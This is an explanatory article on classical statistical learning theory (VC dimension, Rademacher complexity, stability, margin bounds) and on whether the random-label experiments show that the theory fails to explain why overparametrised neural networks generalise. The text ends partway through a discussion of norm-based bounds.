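# Does the Success of Deep Learning Require Rethinking Classical Statistical Learning Theory?

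## What does classical learning theory say about when a model will generalise?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies when a rule fitted to a sample of data will also predict well on data outside the sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in a 1971 paper. For decades afterwards, its main theorems and the practical advice in statistics textbooks both supported keeping a model simple relative to the amount of data and distrusting one that fits its data perfectly. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks by making many small adjustments to their numerical weights, has not followed that advice. Many successful networks are overparametrised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training data. Some predict well on new examples even though they interpolate, which means they fit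 every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones.

Since 2016 many researchers have concluded that the classical theory is inadequate for such networks and needs rethinking. We call this the revisionist view. Others reply that much simpler models behave the same way, and that older parts of the theory already cover this case. Who is right depends a good deal on what the theorems state, so we first need some definitions.

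### The learning problem

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a buyer at a mango stall. The buyer has already tasted some mangoes and wants to use colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to predict whether another mango is good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a prediction rule, or model, marks off part of the square as "good". The theory's one large assumption is that the mangoes already tasted and those still to come are independent draws from a single probability distribution, which the buyer does not know.

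The true risk of a model h, written L(h), is its expected error on new data from the same source. Here that is the probability that h misjudges the next mango. The empirical risk, L̂(h), is its average error on the training data, here the share of tasted mangoes that h gets wrong. The buyer can compute L̂(h) but cares about L(h), and the difference between them is the generalisation gap:

gap(h) = L(h) − L̂(h)

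A model can have a small generalisation gap and still predict badly. If half the mangoes on the stall are bad, a rule that calls every mango good will be wrong about half the time both in the sample and outside it. Its gap is close to zero, but it can't tell good mangoes from bad ones.

The buyer cannot allow every conceivable rule either. For any sample there is a rule that labels the tasted mangoes correctly and calls all others bad, which memorises the data without learning anything about mangoes. So a learning method works with a model class H, the set of functions it can return. H might contain every rule that draws a straight line across the square and calls the mangoes on one side good. For a neural network, H contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. Empirical risk minimisation returns a member of H with the lowest empirical risk. If several members tie, it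 may return any of them. The classical results hold for any minimiser, so their proofs could ignore ties. Ties matter a great deal for a large network, because its class contains a vast number of functions that fit the sample perfectly but disagree about new data.

### From one rule to a whole class

Suppose the buyer chooses a single rule before tasting anything. The empirical risk is then an average of n independent outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that L̂(h) differs from L(h) by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 mangoes and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3%.

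In practice, however, the buyer looks at the sample first and then picks the rule that did best on it, so part of that rule's score is due to luck. If a thousand rules guess by coin flip on ten mangoes, it is more likely than not that at least one will get all ten right.

Uniform convergence deals with this selection effect by bounding the gap between empirical and true risk for every model in the class H at once. H has this property if, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size n large enough that, whatever the distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is smaller than ε in absolute value for all models in H simultaneously. The bound then covers whichever model the method picks, however it picks it. It also guarantees that empirical risk minimisation chooses a model whose true risk is at most 2ε above that of the best model in H. The chosen model's true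 risk is within ε of its empirical risk, which is no higher than the best model's empirical risk, which is in turn within ε of the best model's true risk.

For a finite class the proof is short. Each of the |H| rules has a failure probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²), so the probability that any of them fails is at most |H| times that. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

largest gap in H ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

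The confidence term ln(2/δ) is only 3.7 at 95% confidence, and dropping it leaves √(ln|H| / 2n). The logarithm makes the bound useful, because squaring the number of rules multiplies the bound by only √2.

Any class that a computer stores is finite, so the formula applies. A straight line across the mango square needs three weights. At 32 bits each, there are at most 2⁹⁶ lines, so ln|H| is about 66.5. With 50,000 examples the bound is about 0.026, so a line with a training error of 5% has a true error of at most about 7.6%, regardless of how the buyer found it.

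*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) cites an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million weights that was trained to zero error on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. At 32 bits per weight, ln|H| is about 35.5 million and the bound is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but carries no information. The training set would need nearly 18 million images to bring the bound down to 1, and about 1.8 billion to bring it down to 0.1. The calculation does not imply that the network will do badly on new images, and in fact the network did well.

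### Capacity, and why it is not a count of parameters

Counting the functions in H is crude, because storing each weight to more decimal places enlarges H while hardly changing what its functions can do. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways that functions in H can label n points as good or bad. If H can produce all 2ⁿ possible labellings of some set of n points, it *shatters* that set. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points that do not lie in a row, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

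Once n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of labellings the class can produce is at most (en/d)^d, which grows like a power of n rather than exponentially like 2ⁿ. On 50,000 points, straight lines can produce fewer than 10¹⁴ of the 2⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, a number with about 15,000 digits. With some extra work, this count can replace |H|, and the bound on the gap becomes a constant times √(d/n), again leaving out the confidence term.

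This argument leads to the field's central theorem, which states that for problems with two labels, a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The "only if" half relies on a lower bound. For any method that picks its model from H, some distribution makes the method's risk exceed the best available by order √(d/n). Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) also review this bound in *Deep learning*. When d is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution. So a class is learnable with a uniform guarantee exactly when its capacity, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels, is finite.

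That statement requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution, including the hardest one, so a class of infinite capacity may still be easy to learn on the data people have in practice. The equivalence is also for classification, and in more general learning problems some classes are learnable even though uniform convergence fails.

Rademacher complexity is a second measure of capacity, and it takes the actual distribution into account. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, to each training input xᵢ, let the class do its best to match the signs, and average the result over signs and samples:

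Rad(H) = E [ max over h in H of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) | ]

For models that output +1 or −1, a complexity near 0 means that the class cannot fit pure noise, and a value near 1 means that it can reproduce almost any pattern of signs. Bartlett and colleagues use the complexity of the models' errors, instead of their outputs, to bound the expected size of the largest gap in the class. It is at most twice this complexity and at least half of it minus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. A class that can fit noise therefore contains some model with a large gap. The bounds don't show whether a given training method would ever return that model, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

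Neither measure is a count of parameters. The standard example is the family of rules that label a number x "good" when sin(αx) is positive, which has one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. For any finite list of the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every labelling has an α that produces it. One such α is πN, where N is a whole number whose last binary digit is 1 and whose remaining digits, read from right to left, encode the labels, with 0 for good and 1 for bad. To make 1/2 good and 1/4 bad, for instance, N is 101 in binary, which is 5, and sin(5π/2) = 1 while sin(5π/4) is about −0.7. Since the list can be any length, the family shatters sets of any size.

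Bartlett and colleagues apply the same trick to neural networks. The usual ReLU unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. They add an arbitrarily small ripple to this function and obtain a two-layer network that has infinite VC dimension with only one adjustable weight. VC dimension depends on even the finest wiggles in a function, whether or not any training method would exploit them.

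Parameter count can also overstate a model's capacity. Consider two-layer networks with bounded, sufficiently smooth units, where the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1 and those of the weights into each hidden unit sum to at most B. The Rademacher complexity of this class is at most B·√(2·ln(2k)/n) regardless of the number of hidden units, where k is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. With B = 1, 1,000 inputs and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.017.

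For ordinary networks with no limit on the size of the weights, though, VC dimension does rise at least in proportion to the number of weights. The familiar requirement for more examples than parameters comes from this result. van Erven (2026) derives the requirement in a current lecture course, *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, and presents it alongside the practice of training networks with far more parameters than examples.

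### The price of simplicity

A class of low capacity may contain nothing but bad models. Write ĥ for the model that the method returns and L₀ for the lowest risk that any rule whatever could achieve. The excess risk then splits in two:

L(ĥ) − L₀ = [ L(ĥ) − lowest risk in H ] + [ lowest risk in H − L₀ ]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a predictor using a finite sample. The second is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to H. A larger H lowers the approximation error but loosens the bound on the estimation error. The theorems control only the estimation error, so keeping the approximation error low depends on prior knowledge of the problem, in this case about mangoes.

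Vapnik's method for balancing the two is structural risk minimisation. The learner arranges a rich class into a sequence of subclasses H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, of increasing capacity, and picks the model that minimises

L̂(h) + penaltyᵢ

where penaltyᵢ is the uniform-convergence bound for the first subclass that contains h. A complicated model can still win, but only if it fits the data better by more than the difference in penalties. If every penalty really does bound the gaps in its subclass, then the excess risk of the chosen model is no larger than the smallest value, over all i, of the approximation error of Hᵢ plus twice its penalty. The learner does about as well as the bounds would allow someone who knew in advance which subclass to use.

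Support vector machines and the lasso, both widely used in machine learning and statistics before deep learning, minimise a sum of this kind, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity. Practitioners rarely compute the theory's bounds, which are too loose to use directly, but they took from it the habit of regularisation, which means adding an explicit penalty or restriction that discourages complicated models.

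Statisticians have a related decomposition for squared error. Suppose y equals f(x) plus noise of variance σ², and let f̂ be the fitted function, which varies with the training set. Averaged over training sets and noise, the error at a point x is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)]

The three terms are irreducible noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is how far the *average* fit lies from the truth, and variance is how much the fit varies from one training set to the next. Bias and variance are not the same as approximation and estimation error, though lecturers, including van Erven, often treat them as such. Estimation error compares a fit with the best model in the class, while variance compares it with the average fit.

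The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds for any method. The textbook U-shaped curve also assumes that as a model becomes more flexible, its bias falls and its variance grows, so test error first drops and then climbs. The decomposition does not require bias and variance to move in opposite directions.

In simple cases, making a model too flexible does increase its test error. Berner and colleagues drew 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, fitted polynomials of every degree up to 40, and repeated this ten times. Test error was lowest at degree 3. It was much higher beyond about degree 20, the interpolation threshold, where the model first becomes large enough to pass through every point. A small penalty on the size of the coefficients brought the high-degree fits under control without removing any parameters. A Boston University data-science course still teaches the lesson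 about flexibility with the same kind of example. In *Generalization* (Gardos, 2026), training error falls to zero as the degree rises, but test error is lowest for a cubic.

The best-known statement of the resulting rule is in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. *ESL ch7*, one reader's notes on its model assessment chapter, records the warning that a model with zero training error is overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". Bartlett and colleagues find versions of this rule in most classical texts, and observe that "overfitting" has come to mean both the close fit and the bad predictions, as if the two always occurred together.

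### Three things called "classical theory"

People who attack or defend the classical theory do not always mean the same thing by it. Some mean the uniform-convergence theorems, with their requirement of finite capacity, their bounds on the gap between training and test error, and the method of structural risk minimisation. Others mean the textbook rule of thumb that a model that fits its training data perfectly will probably generalise poorly.

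The rule of thumb does not follow from the theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, low capacity is necessary and sufficient for a *guarantee* of good generalisation, but a method may generalise well without that guarantee. If the labels contain no noise and some model of finite complexity predicts them perfectly, the theorems even justify fitting the data exactly, because the true risk of the least complex interpolating model goes to zero as the sample grows. People inferred the rule from experience with polynomials, splines and trees, and the theorems made it respectable.

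A third usage includes a wider set of tools, most of them also decades old. Margin bounds depend on how confidently a classifier separates the training examples, and on the size of its weights more than their number. The margin analyses of 1998 responded to a puzzle that predates deep learning. Researchers had noticed in the 1990s that some classifiers kept improving as parameters were added, even after every training example was correctly classified. Stability bounds depend on how much the learned model changes when one training example changes; Bartlett and colleagues judge that these bounds do not seem to apply to interpolating models. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much probability a prior distribution, fixed before seeing the data, assigns to the models that training produces. People who say that classical theory handles deep learning usually mean one of these tools, while critics who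 say that it fails usually mean the VC bound.

### Four charges against it

The complaints differ too, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The theorems of classical learning theory have been proved, so they cannot be false. When a network with a vacuous bound predicts well, the condition for a useful guarantee was not met, and no theorem has failed. The rule of thumb is an empirical claim and could be false, but it only describes what "typically" happens, so a few counterexamples would not refute it.

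The theory might be *inapplicable*, meaning it is correct but its conditions do not hold for the networks people use. The bound of 19 is an example. The fault lies in the method of counting all the functions a network could represent, and a bound that takes account of the weights that training found might do better.

A third complaint is that the theory is *unable to explain* why networks generalise. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, this is the most common form of the complaint in the literature. Classical theory explains a method's success by saying that its model class is simple or that it gives up some fit in exchange for simplicity. If neither is true of a network that succeeds, its success needs another explanation. A bound below 1 would not automatically provide one, because the bound can be correct without showing what about the network or the data makes it small.

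Finally, the theory might be *bad advice*. A practitioner who followed it would choose a smaller network, or add a penalty and stop short of a perfect fit. If that leads to worse predictions than a huge network trained to zero error, the advice was bad, even if every theorem is true. Experiments can test this charge more directly than the others, by training networks both ways and comparing their errors on new data.

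## What did the random-label experiments rule out?

Some researchers doubted long before 2016 that the number of weights in a network determines how well it generalises. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, the conference version of a 1998 paper, observed that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, and proved a bound that could account for it. He considered networks of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, and required the absolute values of the weights into each unit to sum to at most A. Take a network with ℓ layers, k inputs and n training examples, and count as a training failure every example that it does not classify correctly by a clear margin. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its true error exceeds the share of such failures by at most the order of

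(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(ln k / n)

where c is a constant. The number of units does not appear, so a huge network with small weights can have a useful guarantee. Depth is expensive, though. The exponent is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten, so for a deep network the bound is hopeless unless cA is close to 1 or below it.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*) trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough to classify all 50,000 training images correctly. Test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples. If size controlled capacity, the larger networks should have done worse, since they had more capacity and no training error left to remove.

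Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the larger networks had lower test error simply because they could approximate the true function better. They relabelled the MNIST images to match the outputs of a tiny network with four hidden units, so that any network of at least that size could represent the true function exactly. Test error still fell as network size increased, even after they randomised 5% of the labels, and they used no explicit regularisation. They argued that most weight settings that fit the data would overfit badly, so the optimiser must be biased towards simple ones, perhaps those with a small norm (the length of the weight vector).

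### Training on labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the problem famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained each network once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with a random label for every image. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them, and its test accuracy cannot beat guessing. They expected training on the random labels to stall, or at least to slow down a lot.

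The random-label experiments used two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. They also used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The ImageNet experiments used the full-sized Inception V3. All the experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a training method that repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

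The small Inception network, which had a bound of 19 in the earlier calculation, classified 89.05% of the test images correctly with regularisation and 85.75% without it. When it was trained on random labels, its accuracy was 100% on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. The other networks fitted the random labels almost as completely. All figures below are percentages except the number of weights.

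| Network | Weights | Test, true labels, regularised | Test, true labels, unregularised | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

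The regularisers here were random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The MLPs had only weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for random labels as for the true ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fit 95.20% of the random labels, again without retuning, and its test accuracy was 0.11%.

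They also corrupted the images instead of the labels. In one version they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, in another they scrambled each image differently, and in a third they replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all three, and began to fit the noise images sooner than real images with random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of similar objects do.

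The last variation replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p. Training error reached zero at every p, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. At intermediate values of p, the networks still did better than guessing, so they had learned from the remaining signal while memorising the wrong labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that a network's training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about its test performance.

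### A small network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. Their construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just before one of the projected points. A unit's output is zero up to its threshold and rises linearly after it, so the first point activates only the first unit, the second point only the first two, and so on. The n output weights can then be set in order, each correcting the output at its own point without changing the outputs at earlier points.

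Suppose three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The first output weight has to be 2, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 at the first point. At the second point the first unit contributes 3, so the second weight has to be −6 to bring the total to 0. The third weight has to be 10 to bring the total at the third point to 1.

For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, as in the experiment, d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that SGD finds such weights in the networks people use.

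### Why the standard bounds fail

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is the average, over random signs, of the best fit that any member achieves, and the random-label experiment came very close to measuring it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this best fit can't be computed exactly in practice. Training gives only a lower bound on it, so a failure to fit random labels would have proved little, but a perfect fit puts the complexity close to its maximum of 1. A single random labelling is good evidence because, for n examples, flipping one sign changes the best fit by at most 2/n, and the result hardly varies between draws. CIFAR-10 has ten classes rather than two, but Zhang and colleagues report that the same observations hold for related two-class problems.

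When a model's answer is either right or wrong, the complexity of its errors is about half that of its outputs, so here it is about 1/2. The bound on the largest gap between training and true error is twice this, or 1, so it guarantees only that a network with no training error has a true error of at most 100%. This applies both to the unregularised Inception network trained on true labels, which has a test error of about 14%, and to the same network trained on random labels, which has a test error of about 90%. VC dimension has the same problem because it also depends on the model class and not on the labels the network was given.

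Even the part of the class that SGD can reach is too rich for a uniform convergence bound. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) later defined this part as the training procedure's effective capacity, the set of functions that it can return on some data set. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if this set were simple, the gap between training error and true error would have to be small even on random labels. Random labels force the true error up to 90%, so the training error would have to be high as well, but it was zero.

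Uniform stability concerns the training method and makes no reference to a model class. A method has uniform stability β if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any example by more than β, whatever the data set. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, give the usual bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the loss is at most M:

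gap ≤ 2β + (4nβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The bound is useful only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. But β is a worst case over all data sets, including randomly labelled ones, so it is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is about 0.9, so β can't be small, and the bound is useless for true labels too.

Earlier theorems showed that SGD is uniformly stable if training is short enough. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) read the random-label result as evidence that practitioners train for longer than those theorems allow. Unlike uniform stability, weaker notions of stability take the data into account. The weakest is equivalent to having a small generalisation gap, but Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard to use.

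### How much does regularisation explain?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether explicit regularisation could explain the networks' success if neither the class nor the training method is simple. They concluded that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not sufficient because Inception V3 still matched 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. AlexNet with weight decay was the one exception, failing to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Regularisation is not necessary because networks trained on true labels still predicted far better than chance with every regulariser off.

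The second half of this claim is less secure than the first. Removing the regularisers lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to 40. An accuracy of 59.80% is still remarkable, since guessing gives 0.1%, but a 40-point gap is large. Zhang and colleagues describe all the unregularised CIFAR-10 models as generalising very well. That description is too generous for the MLPs, which scored about 50% on test images after fitting the training images almost perfectly.

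The comparison between architectures is harder to dispute. Without explicit regularisation, Inception and the three-layer MLP both fitted the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies were 33 points apart. The MLP had slightly more weights. Neither the number of weights nor the regularisers can explain the difference in accuracy.

*Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) describes a more direct test of the link between memorisation and generalisation. The network learned the true classes and a set of random labels in parallel, and a penalty discouraged it from fitting the random ones. Test performance did not improve. Fitting random labels less well lowers Rademacher complexity, which tightens the upper bound on the gap between training and test error, but the result does not contradict that bound because the gap itself need not shrink.

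Critics of the revisionist view have since argued that much simpler models behave in the same way, and the 2016 paper already contains an early version of this point. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to a linear model on a very large set of features. Its test error was 1.2%, and adding regularisation did not help. The method returns the exact fit with the smallest norm, as does SGD on a linear model if it starts from zero. However, the norm was a poor guide to accuracy. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

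### What the argument leaves open

None of this contradicts a theorem. As Kawaguchi and colleagues stress, low complexity is enough for a small generalisation gap but not required for one. They add that the distribution, the training sample and the returned function fully determine the gap. VC dimension depends on none of these. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs, but not on their labels or the returned function. A quantity that depends on the labels or the learned weights can differ between the two runs, so the argument does not apply to it.

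Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned this into a general test. If a proposed measure of generalisation has the same value whether a network is trained on natural or randomised data, it cannot explain why the network generalises when trained on natural data.

Several measures differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) compares four measures based on the norms of the learned weights, using VGG, another convolutional network, on subsets of CIFAR-10. All four were higher after training on random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. Some PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on the learned model, so they could distinguish the two cases too.

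Chatterjee and Zielinski proposed a measure of how much the training examples pull the weights in the same direction. Roughly, it is the number of examples that benefit when SGD takes a step to improve one of them. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet, the measure peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 images, and it was much lower when they replaced the images with noise. For AlexNet it was surprisingly high even on noise, and the difference between real images and noise became clear only when they looked at each layer separately. They also used the measure to derive a bound, which they call extremely loose.

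A measure can pass the random-label test without referring to the network. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) bounds the generalization gap using the Rényi entropy of the data, which describes how spread out the data distribution is. Random labels raise the entropy, so the bound rises too. But the bound depends only on the data, so it is the same for Inception and the MLP and cannot explain the 33-point difference between them.

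So passing the test is only a minimum requirement. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) set a harder test by comparing more than 40 measures across over 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied training settings. Some of the measures failed in surprising ways. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), draws the suitably narrow conclusion from the random labels that "architecture-only bounds and naive Rademacher explanations are usually too weak".

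### Do networks memorise real data too?

A network that can memorise noise may or may not memorise real images too. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences by comparing training on real and random versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They first trained an MLP for a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starting points. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise in place of the images, how often it got each example right varied about as much as chance alone would produce. If the network were only memorising, all examples should be equally hard, so the easy ones suggest that it was using patterns that many real examples share. Adding examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, as expected if new real examples partly repeat what the network has already learned.

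The order of learning differed as well. When Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network memorised the wrong labels. Over the same period, the learned function became more complicated, as measured by the share of images for which a tiny change to the pixels could alter the predicted class.

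Their results also qualify the conclusion about regularisers. Dropout greatly slowed memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. A regulariser that does not prevent memorisation can still slow it, and so change what a network has learned by the time training stops.

Arpit and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that traditional learning theory cannot explain why these networks generalise, but disagree with them about how to interpret the memorisation. They think any notion of capacity that ignores the data set is unlikely to explain generalisation, including their own definition of effective capacity, which ranges over every possible data set. They showed that training proceeds differently on real data, but they did not derive a guarantee from this difference, and they say it remains unclear why networks find solutions that generalise.

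Later work found that networks trained on true labels also differ internally from those trained on random labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment with an MLP, a VGG network and an LSTM (a network for sequences). The weight matrices of the inner layers had low rank after training on true labels, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of what the matrices did, and much higher rank after training on random labels.

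A network trained on random labels does more than memorise them, however. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved under simplifying assumptions that the first layer's weights line up with the main directions of variation in the images. In some settings, a network first trained on randomly labelled images then learned a new set of images faster than one starting from scratch. In others it learned more slowly, because its later layers had specialised too far.

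### What the authors changed in 2021

The 2021 article revises the 2016 paper for the magazine *Communications of the ACM* and adds the word "Still" to the title. It has the same experiments, numbers and theorem, and the same conclusion that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Zhang and colleagues narrowed their claim about theory between 2016 and 2021. In 2016 they wrote that their observations ruled out "all of VC-dimension, Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability" as possible explanations. In 2021 they wrote that the observations rule out "several standard generalization bounds". They also dropped a sentence from the conclusion, which had said that nobody had found a precise formal measure under which such enormous models are simple.

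A new survey section lists tighter bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds and research on implicit regularisation as progress since the first version. The authors also compare the field today with the field in the 1960s, when theorists could explain why the Perceptron, an early linear classifier, generalised if some linear rule labelled all the data correctly. They think their own results on linear models extend that theory, but say the theory does not explain the power of networks with many nonlinear layers.

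## Can a bound that holds for every model in a class explain the success of networks?

The random-label experiments ruled out explanations based on bounds that have the same value whatever the labels are. An obvious fix was to let the bound depend on the weights that training finds. Bartlett had proved a bound of this kind in the 1990s, but its dependence on depth made it useless for deep networks. Within a year of the experiments, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a better one in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). It is still a uniform convergence result, because it holds for every setting of the weights at once, but it is tighter for some settings than for others.

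### A bound built from norms and margins

A network that sorts inputs into several classes gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. Its margin on a training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest of the other scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the weights and every γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·R·ln W / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

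Here n is the number of training examples, B is the typical length of an input vector, W is the width of the widest layer, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. R is the network's spectral complexity. For L layers of ReLU units it is

R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ( Σ (dᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer i can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a small change in its input. The other quantity, dᵢ, measures how far the layer's weights are from a reference matrix that the theorist fixes before training, added up over the units in the layer. For AlexNet the reference can be zero. For a ResNet, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix makes more sense. A layer that stays at its reference adds nothing to the sum.

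The bound has to include the margin because scores have no natural scale. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every score and every margin but changes no prediction. If the reference is zero, it also doubles R, so R/γ stays the same. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes this kind of ratio as a comparison of the network's sensitivity with its confidence. A larger γ shrinks the second term of the bound but increases the first, because more training examples then count as failures.

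The formula does not include the number of weights, and the width appears directly only in a logarithm. Depth can still make the bound large. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 1,024. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of such networks grows with this product in the worst case. However, *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) points out that such lower bounds reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class, and do not cover networks whose spectral norms are around 1 or whose loss is bounded.

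To test the bound, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without any regularisation, once with true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, but the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. Raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels, but margins divided by R were clearly smaller for random labels. By the same comparison, MNIST appeared far easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, appeared about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

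So this bound passes the random-label test. But the experiments used it only to compare networks and data sets, not to certify an error rate. The bound also doesn't explain why SGD finds weights with a small R and large margins.

### Bounds that grow with more data

By 2019 theorists had produced many bounds of this type. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, listed what such a bound ought to do. It should be small, preferably below 1, and apply to the unmodified network that SGD returns. It should change with width and depth as test error does, and rise with the share of wrong labels. No known bound did all of this. They added that the bound should shrink with more data about as fast as the error does, a requirement most people had overlooked.

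Their main test used a fully connected network on MNIST, with a depth of five and 1,024 units per layer. They trained it on samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, and stopped when it classified 99% of the sample with a margin of at least 10. Setting γ = 10 keeps the first term of the bound at or below 0.01, so only the second term matters. They computed this term for the spectral bound above and for a similar one that Neyshabur and others derived by PAC-Bayes methods. The last two columns of the table show the effect of having ten times as much data, calculated from their fitted growth rates.

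| Training | Bounds | Test error | Bounds, 10× data | Test error, 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.066 | n^−0.35 | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

The problem comes from replacing the parameter count with norms, because these norms grow with the sample size n. At batch size 1, the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The VC bound is large, but it at least shrinks like 1/√n.

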